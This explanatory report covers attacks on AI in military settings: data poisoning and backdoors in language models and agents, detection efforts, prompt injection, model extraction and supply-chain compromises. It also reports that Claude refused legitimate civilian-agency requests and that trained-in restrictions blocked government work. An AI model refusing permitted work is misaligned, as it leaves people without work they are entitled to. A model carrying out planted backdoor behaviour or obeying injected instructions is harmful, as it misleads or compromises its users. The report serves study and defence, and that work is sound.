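An attacker could plant a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a small mark, the trigger, to some training pictures and changing their labels. Poisoning without a trigger, by scattering wrong labels through the data, makes a model less accurate in general, though the developer is more likely to notice this. A dishonest supplier could deliver a model with the backdoor already in it.

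### The 250-document study

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. The researchers were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

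The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They normally used 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the normal amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

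They planted a harmless behaviour, in which the model produces gibberish after the trigger. To test it, they gave each model 300 ordinary prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its answers, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 for every size of model.

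Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. A bigger training set therefore didn't weaken the attack, and it gives an attacker more places to plant poisoned documents.

The researchers also planted a harmful behaviour at a later stage of training. They further trained Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply whenever a trigger was present. Success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. An attacker would find this harder to arrange, since developers choose the data for this stage themselves and don't simply collect it from the web.

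Users would notice if a model suddenly produced gibberish, so this backdoor could deny them the model for a while but couldn't mislead them. To make a model leave one building out of its summaries, an attacker would have to teach it a subtler rule, and nobody knows how many documents that takes. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into a usable assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also didn't test image classifiers like those in drones.

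Anthropic points out in its own summary that the main limit on attackers has always been getting any chosen document into a developer's training data, not the number of documents. Someone who could guarantee getting one web page included could make that page longer.

### Do backdoors survive later training?

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both survival and a harmful behaviour in agents, which are language models that can run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choosing.

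They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then put each model through the usual later stages of training with clean data, including examples of safe behaviour. One trigger they tried was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to put in text the agent reads. The other was a company's name in a file path, which the victim's own computer would supply. The table shows the share of test prompts for which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries.

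| Size of model | Trigger that occurs naturally | Trigger planted in the agent's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

An agent that issued the command in 8% of independent tries would have a 93% chance of issuing it at least once in 32 tries (1 − 0.92³² = 0.93). Hu and colleagues think success in any of the 32 tries is the right measure, because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs it to work only once. This holds for an attacker who wants to get into a computer, but less so for one who needs a particular system to fail at a particular hour.

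Later training barely weakened the naturally triggered backdoor in the largest model, which scored 92.0% after the first clean training stage and 92.7% after the last. Ordinary tests would have missed the backdoor, because poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks and, without the trigger, issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

The amount of poison is the main reason for caution. At 0.1%, it was 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in the 250 documents. The attack occasionally succeeded in the largest model with 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in the earlier study. A small amount of text can therefore plant a harmful backdoor that survives, but probably a weak one. However, attackers may be able to insert a large amount. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's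 text, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training set.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. Researchers planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, and one round of clean training on human preferences deactivated it. The results probably differ because this training dealt with harmful requests and so worked directly against the backdoor, while Hu and colleagues' clean data taught the agent how to use a computer and never contradicted the rule it had learned about file paths. If so, later training removes the backdoors that developers happen to train against, but a military can't count on it to remove one it hasn't thought of.

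### Finding and removing backdoors

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It ran from 2020 and tested detectors on models that the detectors' developers had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches.

Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best when the model is small and the defender has similar models to compare it with. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to search for an input that would set off a backdoor. It was arguably the more successful approach, but it takes much more computing power, and a large language model has too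 many possible inputs to search.

Detectors also flagged models that nobody had attacked. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" Trojans. The repair is the same whether an enemy planted the shortcut or the model learned it by accident, so the difference may not matter much to a defender, though it matters a great deal to an investigator trying to find out whether there is a spy in the laboratory.

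An attacker who can try many times could choose a weaker backdoor, one that works less reliably, because it can be harder to find. In one round with language models, the best detectors from four teams distinguished poisoned models from clean ones perfectly. When the evaluators tested the same detectors on a small set of models with weaker backdoors, the worst result fell to roughly chance. In an earlier round with smaller models, however, detectors lost very little accuracy on weak backdoors.

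Reese and colleagues report that removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem. The methods they tested reduce the threat, but a defender can't be sure that they remove it entirely. The programme didn't cover language models with more than 7 billion parameters or models that act as agents. This is a serious gap because the Pentagon now relies on much larger commercial models.

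Some newer methods look better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, a Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner works mainly on backdoors with a fixed trigger and may miss those that depend on context. Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

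That rate matters when poisoned models are rare. Suppose a military screens 1,000 models, ten of them poisoned, with a scanner that detects 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. The scanner would flag about nine poisoned models and 50 clean ones, and someone would have to investigate them all.

A scanner can also help investigators narrow their search without identifying the exact trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) finds prompts that resemble the trigger. For a model that misbehaved after a marker meaning "deployment", the method produced phrases about being deployed, though none of them set off the backdoor.

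### Prompt injection

Prompt injection requires no access to a model's training. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Developers mark which part is which and train the model to obey only the instructions, but it sometimes follows a sentence in the material instead.

An intelligence officer might use an AI system that summarises social media posts and captured documents. An attacker writes a post that contains an instruction, such as to treat reports from a certain town as unreliable. The system collects the post along with thousands of others. If the model follows the instruction, the officer receives a fluent summary that hardly mentions the town. A person who read the same post would probably find it odd and might report it.

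The possible harm grows with what the model is allowed to do. A model that only writes summaries can mislead its readers, but one that helps to plan operations may also search databases, change records or send messages. An attacker could use an injected instruction to misuse any of these functions. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from an AI policy think tank, warns that failures in such tools can lead to misidentified targets even where a human formally remains in control.

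No success rate for attacks on Maven or a comparable military system appears to be public, so the evidence comes from commercial models. In a public competition supported by the UK AI Security Institute in spring 2025, participants submitted 1.8 million prompt injections against 22 AI agents that had their developers' usual safety training. More than 60,000, or about 3.3%, made an agent break its rules. When the organisers tried a selection of the best attacks on 19 models, nearly all the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

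The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. With a 3.3% chance per attempt and independent attempts, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding within 20 attempts. The 3.3% rate comes from models that are now old, and newer ones may resist better. Hu and colleagues' figure of 10.5% within 32 tries is more recent, but it is for planted text that triggers an existing backdoor, not for ordinary prompt injection. Clean models never responded to that text. The test also had no filter on what the agent read or on its commands.

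An outsider who plants a post for an enemy's military AI to read usually doesn't learn what the model did with it, and so can't use the result to revise the next attempt, as the competitors could. If the system uses a commercial model, the attacker can practise on the public version, though it lacks the military's own instructions and filters.

Defenders can limit the damage even if they can't stop the model from being fooled. They can restrict the model that reads outside material to writing text, require a person to approve any action, and link each statement in a summary to its source. The links help only if officers open the sources, and they have little time to do so when a system is producing hundreds of targets a day.

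### Copying a model by querying it

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many inputs, records its outputs and trains another model to reproduce them. The copy is useful mainly for preparing other attacks. The attacker can use it as the substitute model in an evasion attack and test thousands of patterns on it without alerting the owner. Repeated queries may also reveal what data the original model was trained on. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell give the example of an army that learns from the responses of an enemy's classifier that the enemy trained it on secret pictures of a new weapon.

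The main obstacle is access, because an enemy can't open an account on a classified target-recognition system. The officers suggest that the enemy could send out different vehicles and watch which ones provoke a response, but this would be slow, and the enemy would lose vehicles while getting little more than a yes or no from each attempt. Capturing a drone with the model on board would help far more.

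Commercial models are much easier to query. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries can copy the logic of the public models that underpin the Pentagon's systems without breaking into those systems. A copy would lack the classified data and custom instructions that the Pentagon adds, but an attacker could still use it to learn how the underlying model tends to respond, which is useful for prompt injection.

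Owners can try to detect extraction by looking for unusual patterns in queries. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested a well-known detector of this kind in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, a paper they presented at a military communications conference. They simulated an attack with 2,500 queries on a small model that reads handwritten digits.

| How the attacker sent the queries | Share of attack queries detected | Share of alarms that were correct |
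|---|---|---|
| From one account | 46.2% | 100% |
| From 400 accounts, each checked separately | 0% | No correct alarms |
| From 400 accounts, checked together | 83.1% | 100% |
| From 400 accounts, checked together, with 99% harmless queries mixed in | 99.3% | 1.0% |

The detector needs at least 50 queries to judge an account, but when the attacker used 400 accounts, each sent only six or seven. Checking all accounts together solved this until the attacker added harmless queries. In the last test, only one query in 100 was part of the attack and one alarm in 100 was correct, so the detector's alarms were no more accurate than if it had flagged every query.

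That result may be too pessimistic. The attacker's own accounts sent the harmless queries, so an alarm that counts as false in the table could still have led the defender to one of those accounts. The attacker also had to send about 250,000 queries to hide 2,500, and the operators of a military network with a few hundred known users should notice that volume alone. The experiment is good evidence against relying on this type of detector for a public service, but weak evidence about a closed military system.

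It is also unclear how much a copy would help an attacker. In RAND's evasion test, full knowledge of the target gained the attacker only ten points, though it could help more against a military model.

### Data corruption as a strategy

*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that as armed forces come to rely on AI to analyze large amounts of data, corrupting those data becomes a possible military strategy, which could also have profound consequences for civilian users of data. The paper notes that Russia, China and Israel are adopting systems similar to Maven, and that even Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find and target American bases.

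The more decisions depend on a system, the more an enemy gains by corrupting it, and planting false data costs little compared with building a missile. Some American military writers want to exploit this. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly poison the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI. He proposes doing so under the American law on covert action, which requires the president's approval and notice to Congress.

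Conti expects poisoning to take few resources from the attacker but many from the defender, who has to check everything. He thinks the most effective but also riskiest method is to recruit someone inside a foreign laboratory or contractor to introduce small distortions over a long period. An enemy that discovers poisoned data might also stop trusting its AI and return to slower human analysis, so the operation could benefit the attacker even if it fails technically.

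He acknowledges that the United States is itself exposed, because it uses open-source, commercial and foreign data, and that an enemy whose AI killed civilians could blame American tampering. Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, by the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, concludes more narrowly that international law wouldn't necessarily forbid such sabotage against China in peacetime, but doesn't advocate it.

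An attacker who poisons a public source can't know who will train on it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the enemy's developers collect the poisoned data, a 50% chance that the poison survives filtering and later training, a 20% chance that the resulting model ends up in the weapon the attacker is targeting, and a 50% chance that it then causes an error that helps the attacker before anyone notices. The attack has a 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2% chance of success. If it costs $100,000 and success is worth $10 million, the expected gain before costs is $200,000, so the attack is worth trying as long as the expected penalty is below $100,000.

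But no commander could plan an air raid around a 2% chance that the enemy's radar classifier will fail. A jammer that works half the time is far better for that purpose. Conti's insider would improve the odds at nearly every step, but relying on one makes poisoning an ordinary spying operation, with the usual cost and risk of discovery. Poisoning the open web could therefore still serve as a cheap gamble that a state can repeat many times, but not as a dependable weapon.

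In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), the legal scholar Samuel White warns that poisoned data rarely stay within one military system, because civilian and military developers share and reuse datasets. Poisoned data meant for a targeting model could end up in a hospital's software or in the attacker's own models. He adds that states would do most of this poisoning in peacetime, when the law of armed conflict and its duty to spare civilians don't yet apply.

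A backdoor can be aimed better than general corruption because it does nothing without its trigger. Hu and colleagues' file path shows how a trigger might single out one organisation. But the attacker has to know something distinctive about what the target system will read, and the poison still reaches everyone who trains on the same data. This spread gives a state that cares about its reputation or its own AI industry a strong reason for restraint. It would probably matter less to a state already at war.

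Armies have always had to deal with false information. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies invented an army under General Patton to mislead German analysts about where the invasion would come, and the officers at the Army Cyber Institute treat this as the same method as data poisoning. False posts on social media would mislead a human analyst too, so they don't by themselves make a system with AI more vulnerable than one without it.

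Krohley (2025) argues in *Anchoring Intelligence* that AI has increased the scale of online deception. AI agents can now run thousands of false accounts at once and invent news reports or satellite images, and American military systems draw on the same online sources. He recommends using AI to filter out false material and collecting regular, structured reports from people on the ground. Krohley runs a consultancy that specialises in this kind of work, but the advice is sound whether people or AI read the posts, because an enemy can't change what a trusted observer has seen by publishing more web pages.

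Poisoning and prompt injection pose risks beyond those of ordinary deception. Analysts who read the same false report may disagree about it, but copies of a poisoned model will tend to make the same mistake. The mistake can also last. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that once a model has absorbed a foreign state's version of events, only complete retraining will remove it, and that this could colour the summaries the model writes for defence analysts. Complete retraining is probably not always necessary, since further clean training has weakened or deactivated some backdoors. But the owner of a poisoned model may not know that it needs correcting, while an analyst who has been deceived can be shown the evidence and will usually remember the lesson.

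## Access through suppliers of hardware, software and models

A supplier can build a weakness into a system before the military receives it. The supplier's employees write the code, assemble the parts and often maintain the product for years, which gives them an insider's access. A compromised component also gets past an air gap easily, because the system's owner installs it.

Suppliers can cause three problems. A hostile supplier can plant a flaw. An honest supplier can deliver a flaw that somebody else planted in its factory, in its code or in transit, as the Soviets did with the American embassy's typewriters. A supplier whose product is sound can stop delivering it, change it or restrict its use, so even without an attack, the customer may lose something it relies on.

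### Pagers, a software update and remote engineers

On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The blasts killed about 40 people, including children, and injured more than 3,000. The armed group Hezbollah had given its members pagers because it feared that Israel was tracking their mobile phones. Israel exploited that fear by selling Hezbollah the pagers through front companies, under a Taiwanese manufacturer's brand. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, later confirmed that he had approved the operation.

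The sale put a bomb in the hands of each Hezbollah member who carried one of the pagers, and it let Israel choose when to injure them and disrupt their communications. Reuters reported in October 2024 that Hezbollah had checked some of the pagers by passing them through airport scanners, which raised no alarm. The explosive was a thin sheet between two battery cells, and the detonator had no metal parts. According to Reuters, Hezbollah also noticed that the batteries ran down too quickly, but it was still handing out pagers hours before the attack.

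Russia's foreign intelligence service got into American networks in 2020 through an unwitting supplier. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells a program called Orion that monitors computer networks. The intruders broke into the system that builds Orion from its source code. When a build started, their malware swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, then put the original back. Developers who looked at the source code would have found nothing wrong, and the finished update carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature.

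About 18,000 SolarWinds customers installed a software update that contained a backdoor. They had checked the update's digital signature, which confirmed who sent it but not whether it was safe. The backdoor stayed idle for up to two weeks, longer than most security tests run. The intruders then went further into only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies, which fits a motive of spying, since each extra break-in would have raised the risk of discovery. The security company FireEye found the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network.

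The third case involves staff. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems, including some that held sensitive but unclassified data. The engineers couldn't log in themselves, so they sent instructions to Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", who entered them. Many escorts lacked the skill to judge what the instructions would do.

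The Pentagon's rules therefore required vetting for the escorts who typed the commands but not for the engineers who decided what to type. ProPublica later reported that a security plan Microsoft gave the Pentagon mentioned the escorts but not that the engineers were in China. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days of ProPublica's first report. The case is good evidence that an opportunity for attack existed for years, but nobody has shown that the engineers had a hostile motive or misused their position, though Chinese law could have compelled them to help the country's intelligence services.

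### What AI adds to the supply chain

An AI component needs ordinary hardware, software and staff, plus several things that a system without AI doesn't. Armies get many of these from civilian companies. Esti Peshin, a former executive at Israel Aerospace Industries, argues in The Jerusalem Post that such dual-use technology saves money and development time but also brings the flaws of commercial products into military systems.

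Training a large model is expensive, so developers often download pretrained weights (the parameters a model has learned) and adapt them. These weights may contain a backdoor, either because someone poisoned the training data or because someone edited the weights after training. Smith and Ingram cite research in which small edits made a face-recognition model fail only on particular people. Such edits would barely change the model's score on an ordinary accuracy test, because it still works for everyone else.

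**Model files and sharing sites.** A model file can also contain malware unrelated to the model's answers. Many developers save models in a Python format called Pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the model. A computer that loads the file carries out those instructions, including any that an attacker has added. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A year later, despite new protections, other researchers found more that exploited the same weakness. Security researchers testing the site may have uploaded some of these models, so the totals may overstate the number of attacks.

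Safer formats store only numbers, which blocks this kind of malware but doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights. Support for older files can also undo a security fix. The Keras library added a safe mode that refuses to run code hidden in a model, but Smith and Ingram explain that an attacker can bypass it by making the file look like it came from an older version of Keras. Even a fully updated library then loads the file without that protection.

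Most AI models run on free software libraries such as PyTorch, which rely on many smaller packages. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called "torchtriton" to PyPI, the public index of Python software. PyTorch's developers already had a package of that name in their own index, for use with daily test versions of PyTorch. When both indexes offered a package with the same name, the standard installer took the one from PyPI, so people who installed the test version got the counterfeit. It collected usernames, system settings and files from their home directories and sent them to the attacker.

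In a similar attack in March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a scanner that developers use to look for flaws in their code, and through it stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, a popular library that connects programs to language models. They released two versions of LiteLLM that searched for passwords and access keys on any computer that installed them. PyPI removed both versions within hours. Unlike torchtriton, they came from the project's real account, so checking the package's name and publisher would not have helped.

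Attacks on libraries threaten all modern software, including systems without AI that use a lot of open-source code. An AI component raises the risk mainly by adding more packages, which change often.

Developers usually train a model on powerful computers and then compress it to fit a drone's small processor. One method, quantisation, stores each parameter less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 32. Smith and Ingram describe research in which quantisation itself activates hidden behaviour, both in language models and in models that detect objects.

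In a simplified example, a model reports a tank when 1,000 parameters add up to more than 12, and compression rounds each parameter to the nearest hundredth. An attacker sets every parameter to 0.014. The full model gets a total of 14 and reports the tank, but compression rounds each parameter down to 0.01, so the compressed model gets 10 and misses it. Rounding errors normally go in both directions and mostly cancel, but the attacker has chosen parameters that all round down. A test of the full model would find nothing wrong. The military can defeat this version of the attack by testing the model on the drone's own processor, but an attacker could make the failure depend on a trigger that testers are unlikely to use.

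The designer or manufacturer of a specialised chip could add a hidden circuit that changes a model's output or leaks its parameters. Researchers have also copied whole models by tapping the unencrypted connection between a graphics chip and the rest of the computer. This requires physical access, which a repair contractor or an enemy with a captured drone has. The evidence for both kinds of attack comes from laboratories. No malicious chip of this kind has been publicly reported, but that is weak reassurance because one would be extremely hard to find. However, few attackers other than states have the resources to design one.

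No public evidence links the malicious model files, torchtriton or LiteLLM to a weapon, but these cases show that attackers have the motive and skill to use these routes against AI developers in general. Most seem to have wanted credentials and data, which they can sell or use in another break-in, and they didn't need to understand the models.

### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Chinese companies make many of the best of these models. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (November 2026) compares them to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

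The committees' Republican chairs argue that models will be harder to remove than equipment. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. The committees examined three companies as case studies, Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models and expected to need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system.

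These are civilian companies, so their experience doesn't show that any American weapon contains a Chinese model. Such a model would more plausibly reach the military through a contractor, for instance one whose programmers use a coding assistant without knowing which model it runs on. The chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

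Researchers have demonstrated flaws in some of the models. In September 2025 NIST reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. Two months later the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of cases when the prompt was neutral and in 27% when it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. Both tests are now old, and newer models may do better or worse.

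Neither result shows that DeepSeek meant to cause harm. A developer that puts less effort into security training would produce a model that is easier to hijack. The Tibet result looks more suspicious, but CrowdStrike considered deliberate sabotage unlikely. It suggested that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line might have unintentionally made it write worse code on subjects the party dislikes. These results don't establish whether China would deliberately plant a worse flaw.

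The public evidence on that question concerns China's strategy rather than sabotage. The committees cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funding that lets developers sell at a loss. This is good evidence that China wants foreign companies to use its models, and perhaps to depend on them, but a government that only wanted to help its industry win customers would do the same. The report's classified annex may contain stronger evidence.

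China would also have reasons not to plant a backdoor. Anyone can download the weights and look for one, and a confirmed discovery could destroy the foreign market that the state has paid to build. Chinese users of the same model would have the backdoor too. But detection is unreliable, as the TrojAI programme found, and a state might accept the commercial loss if a backdoor could cripple an enemy in a war. The chance that any given model has a backdoor is therefore probably low, but a backdoor is hard to rule out. This is a sound reason to keep such models out of weapons, even if they are suitable for low-stakes civilian tasks.

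The committees accept that running open-weight models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending data straight to China. The developer also can't switch off a copy that a customer has already downloaded, though it can withhold the next version or change the licence. The committees note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. China has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Despite their benefits to customers, open weights give every attacker the knowledge needed for a white-box attack on the original model.

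### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's best-known supply-chain dispute of 2026 was with Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic let the Pentagon use its Claude models for work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. In early March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

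Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a black box controlled by "a hostile party". He also objected that Anthropic's restrictions amounted to a veto over military operations, and that its leaders had questioned Claude's use in one of them. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) supports the Pentagon on the veto, arguing that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

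Anthropic answered that it cannot interfere because, after handing over a finished model, it can't change the model, shut it down or see what military users type. An update is an entirely new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation in question.

Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nobody disputed that Anthropic lacked access to deployed models. The government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had such access and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its case depended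 on whether it could trust Anthropic.

Lin found no good reason to suspect sabotage. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation, and that Michael had written that the two sides were "very close". She also noted that Hegseth had earlier threatened to use emergency powers to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. She concluded that the law covers covert acts, not an open disagreement about a contract, and that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it.

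The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the other law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it held 2–1 that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic admits to training restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The argument over the military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might redesign Claude to block such work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

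The courts drew different conclusions from some of the same events. According to the California ruling, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version rather than the one made for national security users, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about military use, but it shows that trained-in restrictions can stop legitimate work that the developer didn't intend to block.

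The wording of the laws also differs.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions count | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Which actions count | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or other subversion | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or other manipulation |
| Court | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
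| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | The court set the designation aside | The Pentagon may keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work |

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending in November, and the D.C. designation stands until the court acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied too much on a dictionary and that Congress had other threats in mind when it passed the law. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

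The legal dispute is about whether Anthropic fits a definition, but for assessing vulnerability it matters more whether the company is a likely attacker or only a supplier with unwelcome terms. Anthropic can alter Claude, and each new version gives it access, as updates do for OpenAI, xAI and most other companies that supply military software. A motive would set Anthropic apart, but there is little public evidence of one. A company that planned to sabotage a model secretly would have little reason to announce its objections first, and it would probably lose most of its customers if it were discovered.

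There is much better evidence that dependence on suppliers is a problem. Anthropic openly refused two uses that the Pentagon wanted, and a commander whose model declines a task has the same problem whether or not the supplier's reasons were honest. Testing can reveal many refusals in advance, but probably not every one that might occur in unforeseen situations. The D.C. Circuit reads the law as covering both this kind of risk and sabotage, but the two need different responses. A military has to search each new model for hidden behaviour to deal with sabotage. It can deal with restrictive terms, without deciding that the supplier is an enemy, by negotiating, testing for refusals or buying from someone else.

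### Remedies and their limits

No single remedy covers a hostile supplier, a compromised one and one that withdraws its product.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Signed components | Little money, but constant protection of the signing keys | A flaw that someone added before the supplier signed |
| Inventories of parts and data | Staff time, and disclosures that suppliers may resist | A flaw in a part that the inventory lists correctly |
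| Domestic sourcing | Higher prices and sometimes worse performance | A domestic insider, or a break-in at a domestic supplier |
| Several suppliers | Duplicate contracts, tests and training | A flaw in data or software that all the suppliers share |

A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a particular key and has not changed since. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Smith and Ingram recommend signatures or checksums for pretrained models. An installer that required the genuine torchtriton's checksum would have rejected the counterfeit. Neither measure would have stopped the SolarWinds update, which had a valid signature.

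A customer or an independent laboratory can sometimes catch that kind of attack by rebuilding the program from its source code on a separate computer and comparing the results. This doesn't work well for a large model. Training it a second time could cost as much as the first, and tiny differences in the order of calculations would produce different parameters even if nobody had tampered with anything.

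A software bill of materials is an inventory of every package in a product. For an AI component, it should also name the original model, the training data and any conversion steps. An inventory is most useful after someone else has discovered a flaw. When researchers exposed the malicious versions of LiteLLM, an organisation with a complete inventory could look up which computers had them, while others had to search for them. An inventory would also help identify the renamed models that worry the House committees, as long as the supplier knows and admits where its model came from.

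Listing a model's training data is much less informative than listing software packages. A developer can record that a model was trained on a collection of web pages, but nobody has read them all. An accurate inventory could include the source of a few hundred poisoned documents, like those in the study by Souly and colleagues, without raising suspicion.

Buying from domestic suppliers makes it harder for a foreign government to act as the supplier, and it makes suppliers' staff subject to the buyer's own vetting and courts. In September Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). But the House committees concede that American developers don't yet offer an open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on price and performance, so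 a ban on Chinese models would immediately leave buyers with more expensive or less capable open-weight models.

A supplier's nationality is also a poor predictor of the other two problems. SolarWinds, Microsoft and Anthropic are all American. The buyer also has to verify where a product really comes from, because the brand name may not show it. Hezbollah's pagers carried the name of a real Taiwanese company.

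A military that can switch between suppliers is less exposed to any one supplier's terms, but it also gives spies more companies to break into. For illustration, suppose that every supplier handles the same secret data, that each has a 5% chance each year of withdrawing its product and a 5% chance of letting in a spy, and that all these events are independent.

| Number of suppliers | Chance that all withdraw | Chance that a spy gets into at least one |
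|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Two | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| Three | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Adding suppliers makes more sense for a system that must never stop working than for one whose main danger is a leak. A military can gain some reliability while limiting the risk of a leak by keeping a second supplier's model tested and ready on military computers, without letting the supplier see any secret data.

The figures also somewhat overstate the benefit of a second supplier, because suppliers are rarely independent. Two companies may use the same library or collect the same web pages, and a single government could pressure both. A second supplier also helps in an emergency only if the military can switch quickly. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. That may be acceptable in a contract dispute, but it is far too long if a model stops working, or is found to have a backdoor,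 on the first day of a war.

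## How AI in attackers' hands changes the threat to every system

Attackers can also use AI as a tool, which threatens even systems that have no AI component. For example, a language model that finds software flaws can look for them in a radar whose code engineers wrote by hand.

### Cheaper attacks

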